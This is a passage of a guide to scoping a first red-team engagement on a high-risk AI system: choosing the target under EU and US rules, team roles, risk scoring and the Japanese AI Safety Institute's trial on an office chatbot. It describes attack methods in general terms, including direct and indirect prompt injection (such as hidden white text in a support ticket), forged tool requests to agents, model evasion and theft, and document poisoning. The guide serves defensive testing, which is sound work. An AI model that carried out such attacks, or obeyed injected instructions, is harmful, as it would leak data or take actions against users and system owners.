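# Scoping a first red-team engagement on one high-risk AI system: length, team and report

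## What a red-team engagement is and what it can show

Red teaming means testing a plan or system by acting as its adversary. In a red-team engagement on an AI system, a team spends an agreed period trying to make one named system fail in ways that could cause harm, stays within written limits, and delivers a written result. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

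The term is looser in AI. In December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on AI testing. Participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, and acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it. Some practitioners also use the term for safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as evaluation by third parties, which would rule out a company's own staff. A first-time buyer should expect two suppliers to offer different work under the same name, and should ask each what its work involves.

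### One engagement from proposal to retest

A housing association might have a chatbot that answers tenants' questions from the association's own files. The system owner, the manager who is responsible for the chatbot and can have it changed, proposes a test because a wrong or leaked answer could harm tenants. The owner and testers agree on what they want to learn and write the rules of engagement: which parts the testers may attack, by what methods and at what hours, whose data they may touch, whom they call if something breaks, and when they must stop. The testers study the chatbot and write risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong, through which part, and who would be harmed. For example, a tenant might obtain a neighbour's rent arrears. For each risk scenario, the testers prepare an attack scenario, a plan that gives the entry point, the environment and the class of technique.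 They then test for a fixed number of days, called the time box, and stop when it ends, whatever they have found. A failure becomes a finding if they can document it well enough for someone else to reproduce it and judge its severity. The association decides what to repair, makes those repairs, and calls the testers back for a retest, a short second test of whether the repairs hold. The sequence follows the eight steps in *AI security testing*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security.

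### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

Organisations that have never commissioned a red-team engagement have often commissioned something similar, and may think they are already covered. But these similar methods are used to answer different questions.

| Method | Question | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well does the model do on a fixed set of tasks? | A score to set beside other models' scores |
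| Penetration test | Can an intruder get into the software, the network or the accounts? | Security weaknesses and the routes to them |
| Audit | Does the organisation have the controls that a standard requires, and does it follow them? | A statement of conformity and gaps |
| Red-team engagement | Can someone make this system cause a particular harm, and how? | Documented failures, with the steps to reproduce them |

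A benchmark is useful because it stays the same from one model to the next, but this also limits it. Developers may have trained a model on the questions, and once every strong model scores near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine governments and the European Union, covers such tests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document leaves red teaming out of its scope and suggests that evaluators combine the methods.

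A pilot by NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows that different test methods can give very different results on the same application. NIST scored chat applications for risk from 0 to 10, higher being worse, under three kinds of test: a fixed list of prompts, red teaming by people, and use by people with ordinary goals. On a travel planner, scores based on annotators' labels were 0.72 for the five fixed prompts, 3.52 for the red teamers, who were told to make the planner state false travel information with confidence, and 3.06 for the ordinary users. The fixed prompts alone would have made the planner look nearly harmless. On a meal planner, the fixed prompts gave the higher score, 6.30 against 3.74 for the red teamers. Those eight prompts combined allergies, coeliac disease and a taste for raw meat at one barbecue, so the list itself probably contained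 the hard cases. NIST warns against comparing scores between applications, but within each one the results of fixed prompts and red teaming differed too much for either method to replace the other.

Penetration testers look for a way past a computer system's defences. An AI system can fail without anyone breaching its defences, as when a tenant with a valid account types a question and receives a neighbour's file. OWASP therefore treats conventional penetration testing as a separate strategy from AI red teaming, but advises teams to combine the two where a model can reach other software, because the connecting servers have ordinary web flaws. OWASP also uses "penetration testing" for attacks on the model itself, which is another reason to check what work a quotation covers rather than rely on its label.

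Auditors examine the organisation. ISO/IEC's draft guidelines, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, for example, cover audits of an information security management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to protect its data. A company could pass such an audit and still run a chatbot that leaks information if no one had tried to make it do so.

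### How testers work and what they count

In manual exploration, people choose each step based on what the system has just done. Automated tools generate, send and score many inputs with little human direction. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. Some of them run a ready-made set of prompts and are quick to start, but they may miss failures that develop over several turns of conversation. Others supply only a framework, so the team must write its own tests and code.

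Over half of the evaluation tools used an automated grader, a program (usually a language model) used to decide whether an output counts as a failure. In the tools' documentation, CSET found no discussion of how reliable those grades were. It also found no tool that explicitly provided for human scoring. People also find this judgement hard. Before a calibration step, NIST's annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times when asked whether an application had broken its rules.

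The most common number in red-team reports, the attack success rate, is easy to misread. It is the share of attempts that produced the failure the testers were looking for. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that many published rates are based on goals achieved rather than attempts, so a tester can raise the rate by trying more often. The rate depends just as much on how failure is defined. An earlier study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for questions about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten questions and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

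Errors by the grader distort the rate further. If a system truly fails in a share α of attempts, the rate that a tester should expect to observe is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches and FPR the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two systems that both fail half the time, with a grader that is right on 80% of the outputs of each. The observed rates come out at 46% and 60%. Error rates that fit the example are 76% caught and 16% wrongly flagged on the first system, 90% and 30% on the second. A buyer would rank one system as safer when the only difference lies in the grader's mistakes. For a first engagement, then, a handful of findings that a person has checked is worth more than a percentage from an unchecked grader.

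Black-box testers work without knowledge of the system's internal design and settings, so their results give a better idea of what an outside attacker could do. White-box testers have that knowledge and usually get further in the same number of days.

Prompt injection is the attack that comes up most often with language models. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows the text as an instruction. The attacker may enter the text directly in the chat window or put it in a document, web page or email that the system later reads on a user's behalf. OWASP calls the second variant indirect prompt injection. One of its examples is a support ticket containing an instruction in white text on a white background, which the model can read but staff can't see.

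### Three kinds of target

A chatbot that retrieves documents searches a store of files for passages relevant to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. It can fail at the search step as well as through prompt injection in the files. OWASP advises testers to query the search index directly with the credentials of different users. If the search returns a passage that the user isn't allowed to see, the system has failed the test even if the model doesn't use the passage, because the data has already crossed the access boundary. Testers should also check that deleted documents and the old versions of corrected ones are gone from the index.

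An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by sending an email, changing a record or starting a payment. A successful injection against an agent leads to an action, perhaps one that nobody can undo. A ban written only in the model's instructions offers little protection, so OWASP has testers bypass the model and send forged tool requests to the access controls to see whether anything stops them. Constraints that hold in the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth. If a person must approve each action, attackers can target that person too, by creating false urgency or exploiting fatigue.

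A predictive model, such as a credit scorer, takes data about a case and returns a number or a category. It usually reads no instructions, so prompt injection usually doesn't apply. Attackers instead use evasion, shaping the input so that the model gets the case wrong. A loan applicant, for example, might adjust the details he controls until a bad risk scores as a good one. Attackers may also corrupt the training data or copy the model. OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester thinks theft of the model is unlikely and skips the white-box attack. A black-box search finds nothing harmful that an attacker could feasibly submit. The tester then trains a stand-in model on similar photographs, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and finds inputs that also fool the original, one of them with unacceptable consequences, so keeping the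 original secret gave less protection than it had seemed to. Predictive models also fail without an attacker. Majumdar and colleagues mention training data that underrepresents some groups, and the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes and the training data no longer matches it.

Most published guidance concerns language models, although many of the systems that the law treats as high-risk are predictive. CSET observes that discussions of red teaming often leave out specialised models, perhaps because debate about AI safety centres on general-purpose ones. OWASP's guidance is a partial exception, with procedures and tools for both kinds. ISO and IEC are preparing a broader red-teaming specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which they registered as a project in April 2025 and which is to apply to all types of AI system. In the meantime, the owner of a credit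 scorer can follow the order of work in a chatbot test plan but will need different attacks and kinds of expertise.

### Why a clean result proves little

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. One reproducible leak proves that the chatbot can leak, but ten days without one are much weaker evidence that it can't, because an eleventh day, another tester or another technique might have produced one. CSET describes results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", and complains that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

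Time is not the only limit on what a red-team engagement can show. The organisers choose the team and what it tries based on which harms they predict will matter, so the exercise misses harms they overlook. Many exercises test a model in isolation, which cannot reveal failures in how it interacts with other services. A new model version or filter can also make last month's results obsolete.

A clean result is evidence only about the scenarios the team tried, and it is stronger the more skill and time the team spent on them. CSET's survey of tools compares red teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault, and treats a vault that stays locked as evidence that the defences work. In that comparison, a team with only lockpicks and rope learns something about the locks but nothing about whether someone could persuade a clerk to open the door. OWASP therefore recommends that testers report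 untested categories of threat explicitly and treat gaps in coverage as findings.

### The case for pairing it with ordinary testing

Majumdar and colleagues object to treating red teaming as a cure-all. They argue that it began as a way to think critically about a whole undertaking, and that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in finished models. They want teams to question a system at every stage, from first idea to retirement, and to combine red teaming with test, evaluation, verification and validation, the ordinary engineering work of establishing that software does what it should. They also insist that teams track each issue after the test, rank it by risk, fix it, and verify that the fix has caused no new problem. Without that follow-up, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise".

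Spring and Bawa also pair red-teaming with ordinary testing. They argue that AI systems are software and that the features said to make them new are old. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order. The fault was intermittent and hard to reproduce, and it led to several deaths in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues are less sure how much carries over to AI, and concede that its probabilistic behaviour may defeat some methods borrowed from cybersecurity. The disagreement matters little for a first engagement, because the best reason for doing both kinds of testing is practical and comes from OWASP. If nobody has confirmed that a control works in normal use, a tester who gets past it cannot tell whether the attack beat the control or the control never worked. Ordinary tests are also needed after repairs, because a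 filter that blocks every attack may also block tenants' legitimate requests.

Their full programme, with seven stages of a system's life to examine, is too large for an organisation that has never run a test. A first engagement has to be smaller, and its scope must settle five choices:

1. Which system to test, and which version and connections of it.
2. How many days the testers will have.
3. How to divide those days between manual exploration and automated tooling.
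4. Whether the testers come from inside the organisation, from outside, or both.
5. What report the organisation will receive, and who must act on it.

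## Choosing the system: high-risk categories in European and American rules

The European and American definitions of high-risk AI are a good starting point for an organisation's shortlist of systems to red-team. They determine which systems carry extra legal duties, so the organisation needs other information to decide which one to test first.

### How the EU AI Act defines high-risk

Article 6 of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets out two routes to high-risk status. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* gives the text with the amendments of July 2026. Under the first route, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the product-safety laws in Annex I, and if the product must undergo a third-party assessment before sale. Software in a medical device can qualify this way.

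The second route is a list of uses in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or allocates work according to people's behaviour.

A system on the Annex III list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This exception covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It never applies to systems that carry out profiling, the automated evaluation of personal matters such as someone's work performance or reliability. Software that only converts CVs into one file format might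 therefore be exempt, while software that rates applicants would still be high-risk.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission explains as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system. An employer that builds a CV-screening tool on a bought language model and uses it is both. An employer that buys a finished tool and uses it as intended is only a deployer, and its supplier must test the tool before selling it. Borderline cases remain hard to settle. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026)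 came out in May and were still a draft in September.

Most of the European Union's high-risk rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to systems that are high-risk under Annex I from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before its date is exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

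### How American federal agencies define high-impact

The American rules bind federal agencies and leave private employers alone. Russell Vought, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), set them out as director of the White House budget office. The document is better known as memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

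- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive government information

The memorandum also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, and its chief AI officer must be able to produce the reasons on request. A system stays in the category even if a human reviews its output. Classification depends on how much the decision rests on that output, so two agencies could classify the same software differently.

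Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Several had met the requirements, including NASA and the Labor Department. Others had reclassified some of their uses, which may be correct but doesn't change the software. Some still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

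### What testing the rules require

The EU AI Act requires testing of high-risk systems but does not make red teaming compulsory, though a first-time buyer may hear that it does. Under Article 9, the testing must identify suitable ways of managing risk and show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 9*, it must take place before the system reaches the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

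A red-team engagement is poorly suited to that last requirement. Suppose an employer decides in advance that its screening tool may give the lowest rating to no more than 2% of qualified applicants. To check this limit, someone must run a large, representative set of applications through the tool and count the errors. Red-teamers look for unusual applications that make the tool fail, so the failure rate in their attempts is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary applicants. The employer would still need ordinary testing for Article 9, even after an excellent red-team engagement.

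Article 15 comes closer to requiring red-teaming. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not prescribe a method or name red-teaming as a duty. However, a provider that has never attacked its own system will have trouble showing that it resists attack, and a red-team engagement is a sensible way to get that evidence. Under the 2026 amendments, some providers can instead meet the cybersecurity requirement with a system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products.

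Those amendments did not change the testing duties in Articles 9 and 15. They mention red teaming once, in a recital about the new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The recital describes it as a legitimate way to check that a system complies with the ban, where national law allows a defence.

The explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing is in Article 55 and applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. An employer that builds on such a model benefits from this work but cannot use it as a substitute for its own testing, because the developer has not seen the employer's instructions to the model, its applicants' documents or the rule that turns a rating into a rejection.

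M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. It mentions deliberate manipulation of AI as a source of risk but does not require red teaming. Its most useful provision for a first engagement requires an agency without access to a bought system's code, model or data to test it by other means, such as querying the service and studying the outputs, or sending evaluation data to the vendor and getting the results back. Of these two methods, only querying the service allows manual exploration.

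### Why the category cannot pick the target

An employer may have several systems in the same category. Software that rejects applicants and software that allocates shifts are both high-risk under Annex III, and the Act does not rank them. Annex III can also omit systems that would attract an attacker. It does not list agents that pay invoices, for example, although a forged invoice could lead one to send money to a criminal.

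Legal status can also change while the system stays the same. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A CV-screening tool that a private employer puts into service this year may never come under the Act's high-risk rules if its design never changes significantly, though applicants would face the same risk of unfair rejection whether or not the rules applied.

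The organisation can use five criteria to choose which system to test. The first three concern the need for a test, and the last two concern whether the organisation can run one and act on the result. Scoring each criterion from 1 to 3 is enough for a first choice.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Inconvenience | Loss that the organisation can make good | Injury, or loss of a job or the chance of one |
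| Exposure to hostile input | Only the organisation's own records and sensors | Staff and known partners | Anyone outside |
| Power to act | Gives information | Makes recommendations that people usually follow | Acts without approval |
| Owner able to repair | Only the supplier can change it | Owner can change some settings | Owner can change instructions, filters and connections |
| Permission to test supplier components | None, or unclear | Written permission for normal use of the component | Written permission for every component, with a test copy |

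A system's exposure depends on everything it reads as well as on who has an account. An applicant who never logs in to a CV-screening tool can still plant a prompt injection in a CV. A system's power to act includes its influence over people. If recruiters open only the ten top-ranked applications, the tool has in practice rejected the rest, even if the official procedure leaves the decision to humans.

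Permission is the criterion a first-time organisation is most likely to overlook. A CV-screening tool may combine the employer's own instructions with another company's model and a third company's document reader, and the employer cannot authorise an attack on software it does not own. The EU amendments will help some employers. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must then help, including with access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. For Annex III systems these duties begin only in December 2027, so until then permission depends on the contract. A score of 1 for permission therefore rules a system out until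 the supplier agrees, whatever its total score.

### An employer with five systems

An invented haulage company with warehouses in the EU has five AI systems:

- **CV-screening assistant.** A language model reads applications, rates each applicant and ranks them for a recruiter. The company wrote the instructions and the ranking rule, and the model supplier allows testing through its normal interface.
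- **Invoice agent.** It reads invoices that arrive by email and pays those below a fixed limit. The company controls its settings and connections, but the contract with the payment service is silent on testing.
- **Conveyor cut-off.** A camera system stops a conveyor belt when someone comes too close. Site engineers can adjust its sensitivity, and the manufacturer has given no permission to test it.
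- **Shift planner.** A predictive model allocates drivers to shifts from their past attendance and publishes the rota. Only the supplier can change it, and the supplier forbids testing.
- **Staff handbook chatbot.** It answers employees' questions about leave and expenses. The company runs every part of it and has a spare copy.

| System | EU category | Severity | Exposure | Power | Repair | Permission | Total |
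|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CV-screening assistant | High-risk, Annex III | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **13** |
| Invoice agent | Not on the Annex III list | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | **12** |
| Conveyor cut-off | Depends on machinery law | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | **10** |
| Staff handbook chatbot | Not on the Annex III list | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | **10** |
| Shift planner | High-risk, Annex III | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | **8** |

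The company picks the CV-screening assistant. It ranks the other Annex III system last, below an expenses chatbot, because outsiders cannot send that system hostile input and the company could neither test nor repair it.

The choice is close. If the payment service agreed in writing to a full test and supplied a test copy, the invoice agent's permission score would rise from 1 to 3 and its total to 14, one point above the assistant's. The weights also affect the result. Counting severity twice would put the assistant ahead by 16 to 14, while counting power to act twice would leave the two level at 15. A company should use such totals to find out where its managers disagree. If the finance director thinks a fraudulent payment deserves a 3 for severity, managers should discuss that before anyone books testers.

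### Starting with the riskiest system or a simpler one

There is a good case for starting with the handbook chatbot. In its first engagement, an organisation will probably lose time to missing accounts, unclear instructions and arguments over what counts as a failure. Those mistakes would do little damage on the chatbot, because the company already has permission and a spare copy, its staff can judge most answers against the handbook, and a careless tester is unlikely to harm anyone.

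But the company would learn only part of the method. The chatbot reads documents the company wrote, so testers would get little practice with hostile files from strangers. They also would not need a recruiter to judge whether a rating was unfair, or have to trace a bad output through to a rejected applicant. A clean result could also falsely reassure managers about the company's other AI systems, when the one most likely to harm someone had not been tested.

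The better course for this company is to keep the risky target and make the test safer. Testers can work on a separate copy of the assistant, with invented applicants and no connection to live vacancies. Checks for discrimination should also start with invented applicants, because the 2026 amendments allow organisations to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect bias only under strict safeguards and where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The team can still use the handbook chatbot for a short rehearsal, to practise writing up findings. The company then has to rank the assistant's risks before it can set the full scope.

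If the assistant's owner could not repair it or the model supplier refused permission, the chatbot would be a reasonable first target, provided that the company described the exercise as training and kept trying to get access to the assistant.

Systems excluded because the company lacks permission to test them still need attention, since they may still be unsafe. While the company negotiates with the payment service, it can lower the invoice agent's payment limit or have a person approve each payment. The conveyor cut-off needs its ordinary safety tests on schedule, even if no red team tests it.

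## Planning from risk scenarios: the Japanese trial on an office chatbot

An organisation that has chosen its system still has to decide which harms the testers should try to cause, and in what order. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which works with government ministries on ways to evaluate AI, published a method for this in September 2024 and then tried it on a working chatbot. It used what it learned to revise the method, and released the new version, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, in March 2025. The institute has promised further revisions, but its page for the guide showed no later version in August 2026.

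Employees of one company used the chatbot for security work. It answered their questions from a store of internal documents, and none of its output went directly to customers or other computer systems. Many newer systems do more. In a study of evaluation methods, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes a move towards agents. Anyone testing an agent will need scenarios about harmful actions, which the trial did not include.

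### Ten steps from proposal to clean-up

In its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute divides an engagement into fifteen steps. The first ten end with the clean-up after the attacks, and the last five cover the report and the repairs. The institute calls the system owner the "development and provision manager".

| Step | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Set out the purpose, target, schedule, cost and team | System owner, or the security or IT department; senior management decides |
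| 2. Budget and people | Find money, staff and tools; hire outsiders if necessary | System owner |
| 3. Plan | Study the system, choose the type of test and the environment | Red team |
| 4. Environment | Get accounts, access rights and logs; warn affected departments | Red team and system owner |
| 5. Escalation | Agree whom to call and when to stop | Red team and system owner |
| 6. Risk scenarios | Work out what could go wrong and rank it | Attack planner, system experts, system owner, security and risk staff |
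| 7. Attack scenarios | Plan how to bring each risk about | Attack planner |
| 8. Execution | Carry out the attacks | Attack planner |
| 9. Records | Keep the inputs, outputs and proof of success | Attack planner and system experts |
| 10. Clean-up | Announce the end, remove test accounts, restore defences | Red team asks; system owner and IT department act |

The institute wants the red team to include an attack planner and system experts. The attack planner designs and carries out the attacks, and must be independent of the system owner. The system experts are data scientists and domain experts, such as a doctor or a medical lawyer for a health chatbot. An attack planner may know how to get a forbidden answer out of a model without knowing which answers would break the law in that field. A doctor could recognise a dangerous answer but would have little idea how an attacker might obtain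 it. Without both, the team may waste time on successful attacks that do no harm, or on serious harms it has no way to cause.

The Japanese edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), includes a sample final report that lists seventeen participants. Eight form the red team, including five attack planners and two system experts. The others come from the owner's project team and the security, IT and risk departments. Few organisations could spare so many people for a first test, and the institute lets them adapt the team to their size. One person can fill several of these roles, as long as the system owner does not also plan the attacks.

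An organisation with no attack planner of its own can hire one. The institute recommends a contract that covers confidential information and security measures, forbids subcontracting, allows audits where necessary, and sets out who is liable for any trouble the test causes.

For step 3, the organisation has to find documents it may never have gathered in one place, including a diagram of the system and its network, the written instructions to the model, a list of existing filters, and the results of earlier tests. The attack planner uses the diagram to trace where the model's output goes. If another program runs commands that the model writes, an attacker who controls the output may control that program too.

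Steps 4 and 5 include advice that can conflict. A red team can set off many security alarms, so the institute suggests asking the departments concerned to switch off some monitoring or ignore the alerts. But it also wants the testers to report whether the system's operators noticed the successful attacks, which they can't find out if the operators have agreed to ignore them. A real attacker might also strike during the test, and staff could mistake the intrusion for the red team's work. The institute asks teams to prepare for this when they agree on their stop conditions. Leaving monitoring on for at least some of the attacks would be safer still, as would giving the security department a contact who can say within minutes whether an alert belongs to the test.

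### Seven risk scenarios

The institute has teams build risk scenarios from the system's structure, how people use it, the information it must protect, and the safety concerns that matter for it. It lists seven such concerns, and each organisation decides how much protection it needs for each. According to the sample report, the chatbot needed high protection against harmful output, false information and security breaches, medium protection for privacy and for stability under unusual inputs, and low protection for fairness and against high-risk or unintended use. Fairness was rated low because the answers went to employees looking up internal information. It would have to be rated high for a CV-screening assistant. The term "harmful output" also needed a definition specific to this chatbot, since employees sometimes had to ask how hacking works, and blocking every such answer would have made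 the chatbot useless to them.

The participants then discuss each possible attack. In the annex to the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, the attack planner first explains what an attacker might try. Data scientists and the IT and security departments judge whether the attack would work on this system and how much of the system it would affect. The system owner, domain experts and risk managers consider how it would harm the business and its users. The red team leader then decides whether to test the scenario and writes down the reason.

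The institute ranks the scenarios by scoring each from 1 to 3 for feasibility and from 1 to 3 for impact, then adding the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 2 is low.

| Score | Feasibility of the attack | Impact on the system |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 | Known techniques and common tools are enough | The whole system stops, or confidential information leaks directly |
| 2 | The attacker needs basic technical knowledge and must adapt a technique or build a tool | One function stops for a time, or some information leaks |
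| 1 | The attacker needs advanced expertise, a new technique or special privileges | A minor fault that staff can handle in normal operation |

The team in the trial wrote seven scenarios. Its worksheet has the words "high", "medium" and "low", which the table below converts to numbers.

| Risk scenario | Impact | Feasibility | Total | Rating on the worksheet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| R-1: A malicious prompt gets round the chatbot's limits and extracts confidential information | 3 | 3 | 6 | High |
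| R-2: Someone plants false data in the document store and distorts the answers | 3 | 2 | 5 | High |
| R-3: An attacker overloads the system until it stops | 3 | 2–3 | 5–6 | High |
| R-4: Malicious input produces harmful or discriminatory answers | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium to high |
| R-5: The chatbot shows users documents that they have no right to read | 3 | 1 | 4 | Medium to low |
| R-6: An administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake and users see it | 3 | 3 | 6 | High |
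| R-7: Garbled or mistaken input makes the output unstable | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium |

Only risk scenarios R-1 to R-4 require a hostile person. R-6 starts with an honest mistake and R-7 can start with a typing error, so a team that considered only attackers would probably have missed both.

### From risk to attack: the misfiled document

R-6 received the highest possible total. Feasibility scored 3 because an administrator needs no skill to upload the wrong file, and impact scored 3 because the mistake would directly leak confidential information.

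The attack planner wrote three attack scenarios for each risk, 21 in all. Each set of three follows a message through the system. The first scenario tests whether hostile input can get past the checks in front of the model or into the documents it reads. The second tests whether the model then produces the harmful output. The third tests whether that output gets past the checks behind the model. For R-6, the three steps were to make the chatbot consult the restricted document, make the model disclose the contents, and get the contents past any permission checks and filters.

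The planner next turned the attack scenarios into procedures that another tester could repeat. Two procedures for R-6 succeeded. One found the restricted document through its confidentiality markings and the other through its metadata, the information stored about a file.

The trial assumed from the start that the document store contained a misfiled confidential document and a poisoned one. The institute notes that it set these conditions deliberately so that attacks could succeed. The result is therefore good evidence that the chatbot would disclose a misfiled document, but it is no evidence that the company had ever misfiled one. Testers can reasonably plant a document in a first engagement too, provided that they report it, because managers may otherwise start looking for a leak that never happened.

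### Why the team dropped R-5

R-5 concerns mismatched permissions, where an employee can't open a certain file but is allowed to use the chatbot, which can read it. The team wrote three attack scenarios for this risk but didn't run any of them.

The worksheet in the institute's annex shows why. The team first rated feasibility as medium to high and the overall risk as high. It then lowered feasibility to low because nobody managed access rights in that environment, and lowered the overall rating to "medium to low". This reasoning is sound, because if every user may read every document in the store, R-5 cannot expose a forbidden one.

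However, the scoring does not support the decision. R-5's impact remained high, so its total is 3 + 1 = 4, which is medium in the institute's table. R-7 has the same total, and the team tested it. A note on the worksheet also sets medium as the minimum for inclusion. One column heading has a multiplication sign between impact and feasibility, but the published table adds the scores. Multiplying them would give R-5 a 3 and R-7 a 4.

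The team should have marked R-5 as not applicable and left its score unchanged, because the repairs could make it apply. Among other measures, the institute's sample report recommends access controls based on how confidential a document is. Once the company installs them to repair R-6, some users will be barred from some documents, and R-5 will become a real risk because the chatbot may not enforce those restrictions. The company would know to include R-5 in the retest if its records read "not applicable while there are no access rights", but would have no reason to if they read "medium to low".

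### What testers can see and where they should work

Most AI systems combine parts from several sources, and the Japan AI Safety Institute has the red team check where each part came from before deciding how to test it.

Testers can usually do only black-box testing on a bought model that runs on its supplier's computers. They can't examine the model's internal values and may receive few logs. They also struggle to check whether it could leak personal information from its training data, because they don't know what that data was. The supplier may limit the number of requests, and an attack that overloads the service could affect the supplier's other customers. R-3 may therefore be off limits on such a model, though a team could try it on one that the organisation runs only for itself.

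Open-source and in-house parts allow both black-box and white-box testing. Testers can read the instructions and settings, see detailed logs, and adapt their attacks to what they find. Open-source parts also need a version check, because a modified copy of an old release may lack defences that later releases have.

One engagement can mix the two approaches. If the invented haulage company tested its CV-screening assistant, the bought model would be a black box, but the company wrote the instructions and the ranking rule and could give both to the testers on the first morning. It should do so unless it wants to know how far an outsider would get without them.

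The team must also choose whether to attack the live system or a copy. Attacks on a live system can slow it down for other users, and if the system learns from its users, it may also learn from the attacks. The institute asks teams to discuss beforehand how completely they could restore the live system. A staging environment, which imitates the live one for testing, avoids most of these risks, but the institute warns that results there may differ from those on the live system.

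How much test results on a copy differ from those on the live system depends on what the copy leaves out. Testers working with a clean set of documents won't find a file that an administrator uploaded to the live system by mistake, and they can't learn whether staff would notice an attack if the copy lacks the usual monitoring. Permissions also often differ. If the test accounts can see more than ordinary users can, a leak found on the copy may be impossible on the live system.

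The institute allows a different environment for each attack scenario, which could avoid some of these losses. For R-6, testers could attack a copy that contains a planted document while an authorised employee searches the live store for misfiled ones. The search takes little effort and can show whether real documents have been misfiled, which tests on the copy can't.

### Tools first, then people

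Many of the attack scenarios begin the same way, so running each one in full would be inefficient. For example, a technique that makes the model ignore its instructions can help extract a confidential file or produce abusive text. The institute therefore splits the execution into three stages.

In the first, automated tools send the model many prepared inputs (about 10,000 in the trial) that aren't tailored to the system around it. The results show which types of attack technique the model is weak against. Many of the successes the tools report turn out to be false, so the institute has experts check them by hand. Experts may also try attacks that the tools don't support, such as those that develop over several turns of conversation.

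In the second stage, the attack planner works backwards from the harm, deciding what output would cause it and then what input might produce that output. The planner writes the procedures using the techniques that worked in the first stage.

People then attack the whole system, changing their approach based on how it responds. An AI agent can help by writing its own attacks from a given goal and strategy, sometimes including routes the experts had not considered. But the agent needs careful setup, so an organisation can't use one to make up for a lack of skilled testers.

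A model failure does not always lead to harm. In the trial, the model produced harmful text, but the institute judged it unlikely to cause much harm because employees reviewed the answers before anything reached a customer. The same output from a public chatbot would have been a more serious finding.

The Japan AI Safety Institute reports how many procedures the team used at this last stage:

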